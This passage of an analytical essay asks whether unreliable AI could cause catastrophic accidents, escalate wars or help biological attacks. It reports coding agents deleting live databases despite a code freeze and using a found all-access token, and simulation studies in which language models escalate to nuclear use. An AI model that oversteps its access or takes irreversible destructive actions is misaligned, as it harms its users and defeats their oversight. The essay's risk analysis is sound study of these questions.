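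Knight's accident injured nobody, and the loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe in California's law on large AI developers. Knight also bore most of the loss. It was pushed to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and merged with a competitor the year after the accident. Other traders got better or worse prices than they should have. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

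### What AI agents with too much access have broken

AI agents have since caused similar accidents, though much smaller ones. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the running system, but it was evidently only an instruction to the agent and did not technically block changes.

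A more serious accident happened at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, in April 2026. Its coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database along with the backups stored beside it. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes what went wrong from the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access but had not made it obvious which one to choose. The agent used the token it found to send a delete command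 through an old interface, which deleted the data immediately. On Railway's website, the user would have had 48 hours to undo the same deletion. Railway later recovered all the data from copies it kept elsewhere and extended the 48-hour delay to the old interface.

In December 2025, an interruption hit a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and its cause is disputed. The news site The Decoder, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, reported that an AI coding tool called Kiro had deleted and recreated a system, causing a 13-hour outage. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cites employees who said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon blamed a human mistake in setting permissions, and said that the interruption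 affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. On either account, a person or an AI tool had more access than intended. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

Amazon's online shop had larger failures in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from paying. One outage reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders and another to 6.3 million, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki. The AI had no authority in that case. An engineer followed its advice, so a rule that a human must take every action would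 not have helped.

These accidents fall far short of catastrophe, and none of the accounts mentions an injury. PocketOS lost more than a day of service but in the end no data, and AWS customers lost a cost report. If Amazon's average order is worth $40 (an invented figure), the 6.3 million lost orders come to about $250 million, though many of those shoppers presumably came back later. Amazon has not said whether the AI tool's advice caused that outage.

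Such accidents are no longer rare. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells security software and has an interest in a high count. The number is also a poor guide to the risk of mass death, however many databases agents delete, because an accident can kill people only if the agent is connected to something that can hurt them.

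### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents to stay small

Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations will be slow to make that connection. In earlier research, they listed about 50 kinds of software that help decide how to treat people by predicting their behavior, such as the risk that they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use decades-old statistics and a few hand-picked inputs. None uses a transformer, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. They attribute this largely to safety, since nobody can test a complicated model in every situation where it will be used. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices in the United States, slow adoption further. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for similar reasons.

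They also argue that a system has to earn authority. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example against the fear of a misaligned superintelligence, but it is a stronger argument against the fear of accidents. An unreliable system will usually fail visibly in early trials, whereas a deceptive one might behave well until it had power.

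Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies have a financial reason to control AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its license. They admit that competition has often made companies careless, as it did with steamboats, mines and meatpacking. In their view, this happened because the companies could make others pay for accidents, and it stopped when regulators made the companies pay.

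Engineers also have well-tested ways to limit accidents. They can give each program only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a preset limit. A circuit breaker would have saved Knight most of its money, and narrower access would have protected PocketOS. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying it needs separate treatment.

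### How well this holds up in 2026

So far, the evidence mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor about settings where lives are at stake. The agents in these accidents were used by software companies and an online shop, and none ran a hospital or a power station. Railway and Amazon also tightened their controls afterwards, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

The idea that systems must earn authority has held up less well, because it assumes that somebody decides how much authority a system gets, and at PocketOS nobody did. The agent got its access from a token that someone had left in a file. The Financial Times quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer in the December incident had "broader permissions than expected". Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had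 a mature way of governing them. This shows that many businesses give agents access before they know how to control them, though it doesn't show that hospitals or power companies are being reckless.

The Knight case counts against the argument about financial incentives. Knight paid for nearly all of its own accident. It had been under a legal duty to prevent this kind of error since July 2011, and its chief executive had signed a defective certificate about its controls in March 2012. The incentives were about as strong as Narayanan and Kapoor could want, yet the accident happened because nobody at the firm had thought of it. Incentives work only on risks that managers can see. They are also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and an accident that killed thousands of people would cost far more than most companies are worth.

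Narayanan and Kapoor concede a version of this last point. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data, and its maker going out of business afterward would be little comfort. They answer that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident, and that governments should prevent that concentration. This may be good advice, but it reduces the risk only if governments follow it.

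Narayanan and Kapoor make another exception for harms that are hard to trace. Social media companies arguably neglected safety when they designed the algorithms that choose what users see, and regulators were slow to respond. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to a fault or a driver, but researchers still disagree about how social media has affected its users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

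On this point the Amazon cases look more like social media. Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about whether AI had caused a 13-hour outage, though Amazon presumably had full records of what happened. Roytburg reports that an internal document for a meeting about the March failures at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. A patient who suspected that an AI system had contributed to a wrong diagnosis would have much less evidence. If people cannot trace accidents to AI, companies will not pay for them and will lose much of their incentive to prevent them.

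Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that adoption might become too fast for regulators, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks. A run of outages in November 2026 is nearly an example. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, reports that sources from Wall Street and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that the outages happened because AI models had found many security flaws and organizations had rushed out more repairs at once than their systems could handle. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also attributes some of the failures to such repairs. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thinks the outages were probably not connected to one another, although the weaknesses behind them might be.

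If the sources in Congress were right, AI found real flaws, and people caused these outages by rushing to fix them. That would mean the outages were not caused by AI being unreliable or having too much authority. They still weaken the case for relying on slow adoption, because a bank that takes years to give AI access to its own systems may still have to respond within weeks to flaws that AI has found in them.

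### What an accident would need in order to kill many people

An AI accident could cause mass casualties only if an agent, or a person who trusts its advice, controlled something that can hurt people, such as a water plant, a power grid or the drug doses in a hospital. A failure at one badly placed site might be enough to kill 50 people. Killing thousands or millions would almost certainly require many sites to fail together, most likely because they share a model.

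Suppose that 100 hospitals each use a different AI system, and that each system fails dangerously on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. On average, one hospital fails every ten days, and the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is practically zero. Now suppose that all 100 use the same model and that the failure comes from the model itself, perhaps after a faulty update. The average number of failures is the same, but all 100 hospitals now fail at once about every three years. Staff can usually cope with one failing hospital by sending patients to another, but not when every hospital has the same problem.

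Companies may not know that they share a weak point. The Stack reported that in May 2026 an automated action by Google Cloud cut off Railway without warning, taking down Railway and its customers' services for eight hours. The Stack did not attribute the cutoff to AI. Some of the customers who chose Railway may not have realized how much they depended on Google. Similarly, two hospitals could buy software from rival suppliers without knowing that both rely on the same AI model.

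The people in charge would also have to be unable to take over in time. PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept copies that the agent's command did not destroy. Engineers can switch power lines by hand if the grid company still employs enough of them and they have practised. Physical limits, such as a valve that can open only so far, also help because they do not depend on software. But restoring a backup cannot undo a fatal dose given to a patient.

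Suppose most power companies in a cold region use agents built on one model to decide which lines to disconnect for repairs. An update makes the model misread a common type of sensor, and during a freezing week the agents disconnect healthy lines across the region. The companies cut their control-room staff years ago, so restoring power takes six days, and several thousand people die in unheated homes. The AI is no better than a careless trainee, but it can cause this much harm because most of the companies rely on the same model without anyone checking its decisions, and regulators have let them.

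If dangerous access, a shared failure and the lack of a manual fallback each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of all three together would be 0.1%. They are probably not independent, because a company that wants to save money has a reason to buy the most popular model, connect it to its equipment and dismiss the people who could run that equipment by hand. The chance of all three could therefore be well above 0.1%, though nobody has the data to estimate it.

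Doubts about AI's abilities do not rule out such an accident, because AI's mistakes would cause it. To dismiss it, a skeptic has to argue that companies and regulators will keep unreliable AI away from critical controls or keep a way to run them without it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a reasonable case for this where a regulator already inspects the equipment. The case is weaker for the ordinary software companies that hospitals and power companies also depend on, because in 2026 some of those software companies were giving agents access that nobody had meant them to have.

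## Could unreliable AI start or escalate a war?

An AI agent must be given access to the grid before it can cut off a city's electricity, but a missile-warning system can cause a much worse disaster without controlling any weapons, by giving false information to the people who control them. Computers far simpler than today's AI gave false warnings of attack several times during the Cold War.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

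On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a large Soviet attack on the United States. At three in the morning, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way, according to a memoir by Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, quoted in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012). The reported number rose to 2,200. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Brzezinski was about a minute away from calling Carter to recommend a nuclear response when he learned that the alarm was false.

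A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The test data reached the live system for only three minutes, but NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before calling the president, and Gizmodo reports that he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected an attack. The Soviet leadership later complained to Washington about the incident, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Alerts are themselves risky because a country that sees enemy bombers prepare for war may start preparing too.

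On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the system was new and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

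In 1979, people checked the warning against sensors that the training tape had not affected. Petrov used his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which was not part of the satellite data. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused another false alarm. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980* recounts that American operators caught it because their screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200.

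People may not catch the next false alarm. Every known false alarm is one that somebody caught, because an uncaught one would probably have started a nuclear war. After the 1979 incident, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### How modest AI could add to the danger

A rough formula shows where AI could make a difference:

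yearly risk of a mistaken launch = false alarms per year × chance that people fail to catch each one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a serious false alarm every ten years and its officers have a 1% chance of failing to catch it. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.1% a year, or about 3% over 30 years. If AI doubled the number of false alarms and raised the chance of missing one to 5%, the risk would be 1% a year, or about 26% over 30 years.

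AI could cause more false alarms. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a model to recognize one mostly from simulations. Such a model might mistake an unfamiliar event for an attack, as the Soviet satellites did with sunlight. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports might also add false details. But a well-tested model could prevent some false alarms by flagging when radar and satellite data conflict.

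People are much more likely to miss a false alarm when they have less time to check it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it and reaching the president use up much of that. AI could leave more time for checking by analyzing the data faster. But that time may be lost if commanders come to expect an answer within three minutes, or fear that the enemy's AI lets it strike sooner. During the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, an officer who had to answer after three minutes would have had little to go on except the data from the training tape that caused it.

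People also miss errors when they trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Petrov had good reason to doubt a new system, but he would have found it much harder to overrule one that had been right a thousand times. If a language model had summarized all of NORAD's data on one clear page for Brzezinski in 1979, with the training tape presented as genuine and the radars that showed nothing left out, he would have lost the independent check that stopped him.

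*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does little about false alarms. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, people were in control throughout, and the danger was that they would act on a machine's false warning.

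### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models act for invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

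In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer, though now outdated, models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had the models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

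At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. A model that looks safe in one kind of test may therefore behave differently in another.

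The rules of the game explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so using a nuclear weapon was often a good move. Random accidents also sometimes pushed a model's chosen action up by one to three steps. All-out nuclear war happened three times; Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents caused the other two cases. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the effect of deadlines is hard to separate from that of the scenarios that contained them.

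League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result at first. Their models set their own goals and could make any move they described. In two versions of a border crisis, the models avoided war. When League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models started using nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so they cannot tell whether escalation comes from the models or from the goals that designers give them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that it comes from the training data, because books on nuclear strategy cover threats in much more detail than how to back down.

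Jensen and colleagues asked single questions instead of running a game. Eight models chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use, in 76 crisis scenarios. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, though nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%. Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because each of Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The remaining difference presumably comes from Payne's rules, deadlines and accidents, and from differences between the models.

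The models' inconsistency is more worrying than either percentage. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that a model's choice can also depend on the language of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, partly because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

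We can learn little from these studies about how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, but they are good evidence that its advice can change for irrelevant reasons. They also leave out the people in a real command system, so they don't measure how often a general would ignore a model's advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists. The danger from bad advice depends on how closely those strategists check it, which can't be measured in a simulation where models play every part.

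### Skeptics who see grave danger in military and nuclear uses

The United States has already used AI extensively in conventional war. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran, where it ran through a military data system called Maven. ARI considers the spread of AI into many kinds of military work more urgent than fully autonomous weapons. According to Responsible Statecraft, American forces used AI targeting tools to strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. At that pace, officers may be tempted to approve whatever the software suggests, although many teams can share the checking and planners may have chosen some targets weeks earlier.

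Striking the wrong target could widen a war if it killed another country's troops or diplomats. In 1999 the United States, relying on outdated maps, bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. China protested furiously but did not respond with force. Targeting errors happen without AI, and even a serious one need not lead to escalation. But if AI helps an army strike far more targets, it will also produce more errors unless the error rate falls proportionally.

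Mary "Missy" Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now runs a robotics center at George Mason University, wants governments to ban generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that the ban should last until engineers can model and predict the AI's hallucinations, meaning the false statements it makes up. This condition is sensible because a commander can plan around a known failure rate but not around unpredictable failures. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a model that only summarizes a missile warning for an officer. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*, Cummings adds that testing military AI only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. She calls for physical test ranges, though these cannot reproduce a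 nuclear crisis either.

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she called the risk that language models would soon lead to a general AI that causes human extinction "hypothetical and unproven". But in *Mind the Gap* (2024), she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that speculation about AI helping to build weapons of mass destruction had distracted people from the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and targeting. They wrote that its failures could kill civilians and escalate conflicts.

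Khlaaf sees a similar danger in civilian nuclear power. Companies including Microsoft want to use language models to draft nuclear plants' licensing documents. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn that even a tiny mistake in this process could be catastrophic, and that giving models sensitive nuclear data could help other countries build weapons. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban.

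The warning about tiny mistakes seems overstated, since a mistake in a document would cause harm only if human reviewers missed it and several layers of safety equipment then failed. Guerra and Khlaaf argue more convincingly that the purpose of licensing is to make engineers work out why the plant is safe, which they have to do to write a safety case. If a model writes the safety case and engineers only check the wording, perhaps nobody will do that work.

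### Is hype itself a cause of the danger?

In 2023, Marcus warned about unreliable AI with too much access. He has since argued, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that people who made exaggerated warnings that superhuman AI was close helped bring unreliable AI into military use. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Governments then began using the unreliable technology in war, where it could accidentally escalate a conflict and perhaps kill thousands or millions of people.

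If Marcus is right, doom and hype share an inflated premise, as the one-package claim holds, but that premise is itself dangerous because officials act on it. Skeptics would then have a reason to fear catastrophe that believers in the hype do not.

Marcus's main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a danger to national security. Marcus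 writes that the Pentagon then got OpenAI to sign a weaker contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two legal grounds to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

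The dispute is weak evidence that hype drove the government. Marcus says only that Hegseth was aggressive "perhaps in part" because of it. A defense ministry might object to any supplier that restricts how it uses a product, whether or not the product is overrated. The California ruling suggests that the government wanted to punish a critic, and the Washington ruling suggests that it feared depending on a supplier that might refuse. The conduct of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also counts against Marcus's account. Amodei has made some of the boldest forecasts about AI, yet he refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for autonomous weapons.

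Military interest in AI also began long before the current excitement. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) traces it to a robot built between 1966 and 1972 and a logistics program from the late 1980s. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which grew into the Maven system. But the Belfer Center also cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Marcus's account could explain that increase, but officials may also have correctly noticed that AI was becoming more useful.

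Some officials were also skeptical of the hype. According to Public Citizen, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that a chatbot advising on new battlefield technology had better be right 99.999% of the time, or all but once in 100,000 answers. The models in these nuclear tests did not meet that standard, since they could not reliably repeat their own answers.

Guerra and Khlaaf have better evidence for hype as a cause. They describe a "purported AI arms race" being used to justify weaker nuclear oversight, and cite Trump's May 2025 order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The principles being challenged include the assumption that even a small dose of radiation carries some risk, and the rule that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry for the Benefit of AI Firms*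 adds that the government justifies the extra risk by promising a technological edge over rivals and wide social benefits from AI. Officials themselves give AI's importance as a reason for accepting more danger, though some may have wanted weaker rules anyway and used AI as an excuse.

Hype therefore probably contributes to dangerous deployment, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause. The kind of hype also matters. Someone who overestimates how soon AI will surpass people may still test it carefully, but overestimating its reliability removes the reason to test it and would lead an officer to believe a false warning.

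### The part that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against expecting large AI accidents does not apply to war. They call military AI a concern but leave it out of their analysis. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI will be adopted slowly, largely because of regulators, but armed forces mostly regulate themselves, keep their failures secret and worry that an enemy will adopt AI first. In 2026, Trump ordered that AI be "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats", and its use in the Iran war shows that armed forces can quickly adopt it for decisions about whom to kill.

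Congress may impose some limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has approved legislation that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and would create a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure that the AI and autonomous systems it covers work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

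## Does a catastrophic biological attack need more than expert-level help from AI?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and their governments can decide how far to trust AI with them. A biological attack, by contrast, could come from a small group or even one person, and the common fear is that AI will teach such people what only trained scientists know today. Whether that fear relies on hype depends on how much help the AI would have to give.

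### Raising the ceiling and widening the pool

AI could make possible an attack that no human expert could carry out, for instance with a pathogen unlike any in nature. That would require AI to surpass the best biologists at something important, so a capability skeptic has good reason to doubt that it will happen soon. But AI could also let more people do what experts can already do. For this, it only needs to pass on some of what experts know to people who lack it. The modest capability assumption allows this, because it grants that AI can give expert-level help.

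GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents can now run some of the specialized AI programs that biologists use for design work. This both gives more people access to the programs and lets experts test far more designs than before. But an expert who tests more designs may still find nothing that a larger team would have missed, so the extra testing extends what experts can achieve only in a mild sense.

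Anthropic's safety policy makes a similar distinction. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic says a model crosses the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Even the higher threshold does not require superhuman AI, since the model only has to replace one of a few world-leading people. But it would have to do so reliably, which the modest capability assumption rules out.

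A biological attack could be catastrophic without AI that goes beyond what experts can already do. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, and the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program in the 1970s and 1980s without AI. An attack with a known disease could easily pass California's threshold. But extinction would probably take something worse than anything experts can make now, so a skeptic who doubts that AI will make such a weapon possible has a decent reason to set aside extinction from a biological attack.

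### What a wider pool does to the risk

A simple model shows why biosecurity researchers worry about the size of the pool:

expected attacks a year = people able × share who try × chance of success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have enough knowledge and skill to make a serious attempt at an attack, that one in a million of them tries each year, and that each attempt has a 5% chance of success. That gives 0.0005 successful attacks a year, or one every 2,000 years. Now suppose that AI raises the number of capable people to a million and the same fraction tries each year, but the newcomers are less competent, so the average chance of success falls to 0.5%. That gives 0.005 successful attacks a year, or one every 200 years. The rate rises tenfold even though the average attacker is ten times less likely to succeed, because there are a hundred times as many potential attackers.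 Over 30 years, the chance of at least one successful attack rises from about 1.5% to about 14%.

The newcomers could be far less likely to succeed than this and still add substantial risk. If the original 10,000 people keep their 5% chance, the other 990,000 would double the total risk with a success rate of only about one in 2,000. AI help could therefore be dangerous even if it is useless to nearly everyone who gets it.

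Some people believe that AI will increase the number of people able to carry out a catastrophic biological attack. Critics reply that reading instructions doesn't give anyone that ability, or that the newcomers would be so unlikely to succeed that their number hardly matters. Other researchers worry more about people who already have the ability, because AI might raise their chance of success. Narayanan and Kapoor want to lower every attacker's chance of success by putting obstacles in their way, regardless of how AI changes the number of people able to attack.

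We have the least evidence about the share who try, because so few people ever have. The model applies the same share to everyone, which could be wrong in either direction. Years of scientific training may put off people with violent aims, in which case newcomers would try more often than today's experts. But most people who want to kill strangers may prefer a gun, even if AI could help them carry out a biological attack.

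### Aum Shinrikyo and the problem of know-how

The main objection is that biology is hard to learn from text. Scientists rely on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, a place to work and a long time without being noticed, none of which a chatbot supplies.

The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, but its several attempts to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The cult's best-known attack, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. If a rich organization with its own scientists could not carry out a successful biological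 attack, a lone amateur with a chatbot seems unlikely to manage one.

But Aum also made basic mistakes that its own people apparently missed, including releasing a harmless strain of bacteria. A competent adviser might have caught some of these, so the case could equally be evidence that expert-level help is most dangerous when given to a group that already has money, equipment and some training. This one case can't show whether better advice would have been enough, because a cult that had to work in secret and please an erratic leader might have failed whoever advised it.

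*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the objection lumps together skills that differ widely in difficulty. The researchers, who write for the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, estimate that people can learn basic handling techniques within days with supervision or weeks without it, learn to follow a written procedure without missing steps in weeks to months, and learn to diagnose an undocumented failure in years. They say the simplest forms of misuse require only the easier skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022 and the roughly 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms.

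Those students had teachers and could ask for help, so the numbers are weak evidence of how well someone would learn alone and in secret. They do suggest that the typical newcomer knows more than the complete amateur critics picture. At that rate, American universities produce a million biology graduates in about eight years. Many of them can already do basic laboratory work and mainly lack specialist knowledge, which is what a language model is best able to provide.

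### What happened when novices tried it

The first studies of uplift tested only written plans, with no laboratory work. In a study published in 2024, RAND had teams play attackers, some with a language model from 2023 and others with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding test. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, while the other 76 could use only the internet.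 The three core tasks stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus in the trial was harmless. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and the people who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without AI. The AI group did better on most individual tasks. On the core task that most people managed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI did the same for an attacker's overall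 chance of success and changed nothing else, the first figure in the misuse model would rise from 0.0005 to 0.0007 attacks a year, far less than a tenfold increase.

This result surprised people who had followed AI's test scores. A researcher who helped run the trial recalls in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most of the experts and professional forecasters who predicted the trial's outcome expected AI to help more than it did, and several then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

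The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but provides little evidence about a moderate one. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and that seems fair.

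Five people finished without AI, and four finished with it. The five had almost no experience and nobody to ask, but they managed with web searches. They also had a fully stocked laboratory and simplified, separate tasks, so Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that they could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone. Still, some people succeeded without hands-on skill, and in the misuse model a small minority is enough.

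### Why the test scores misled people

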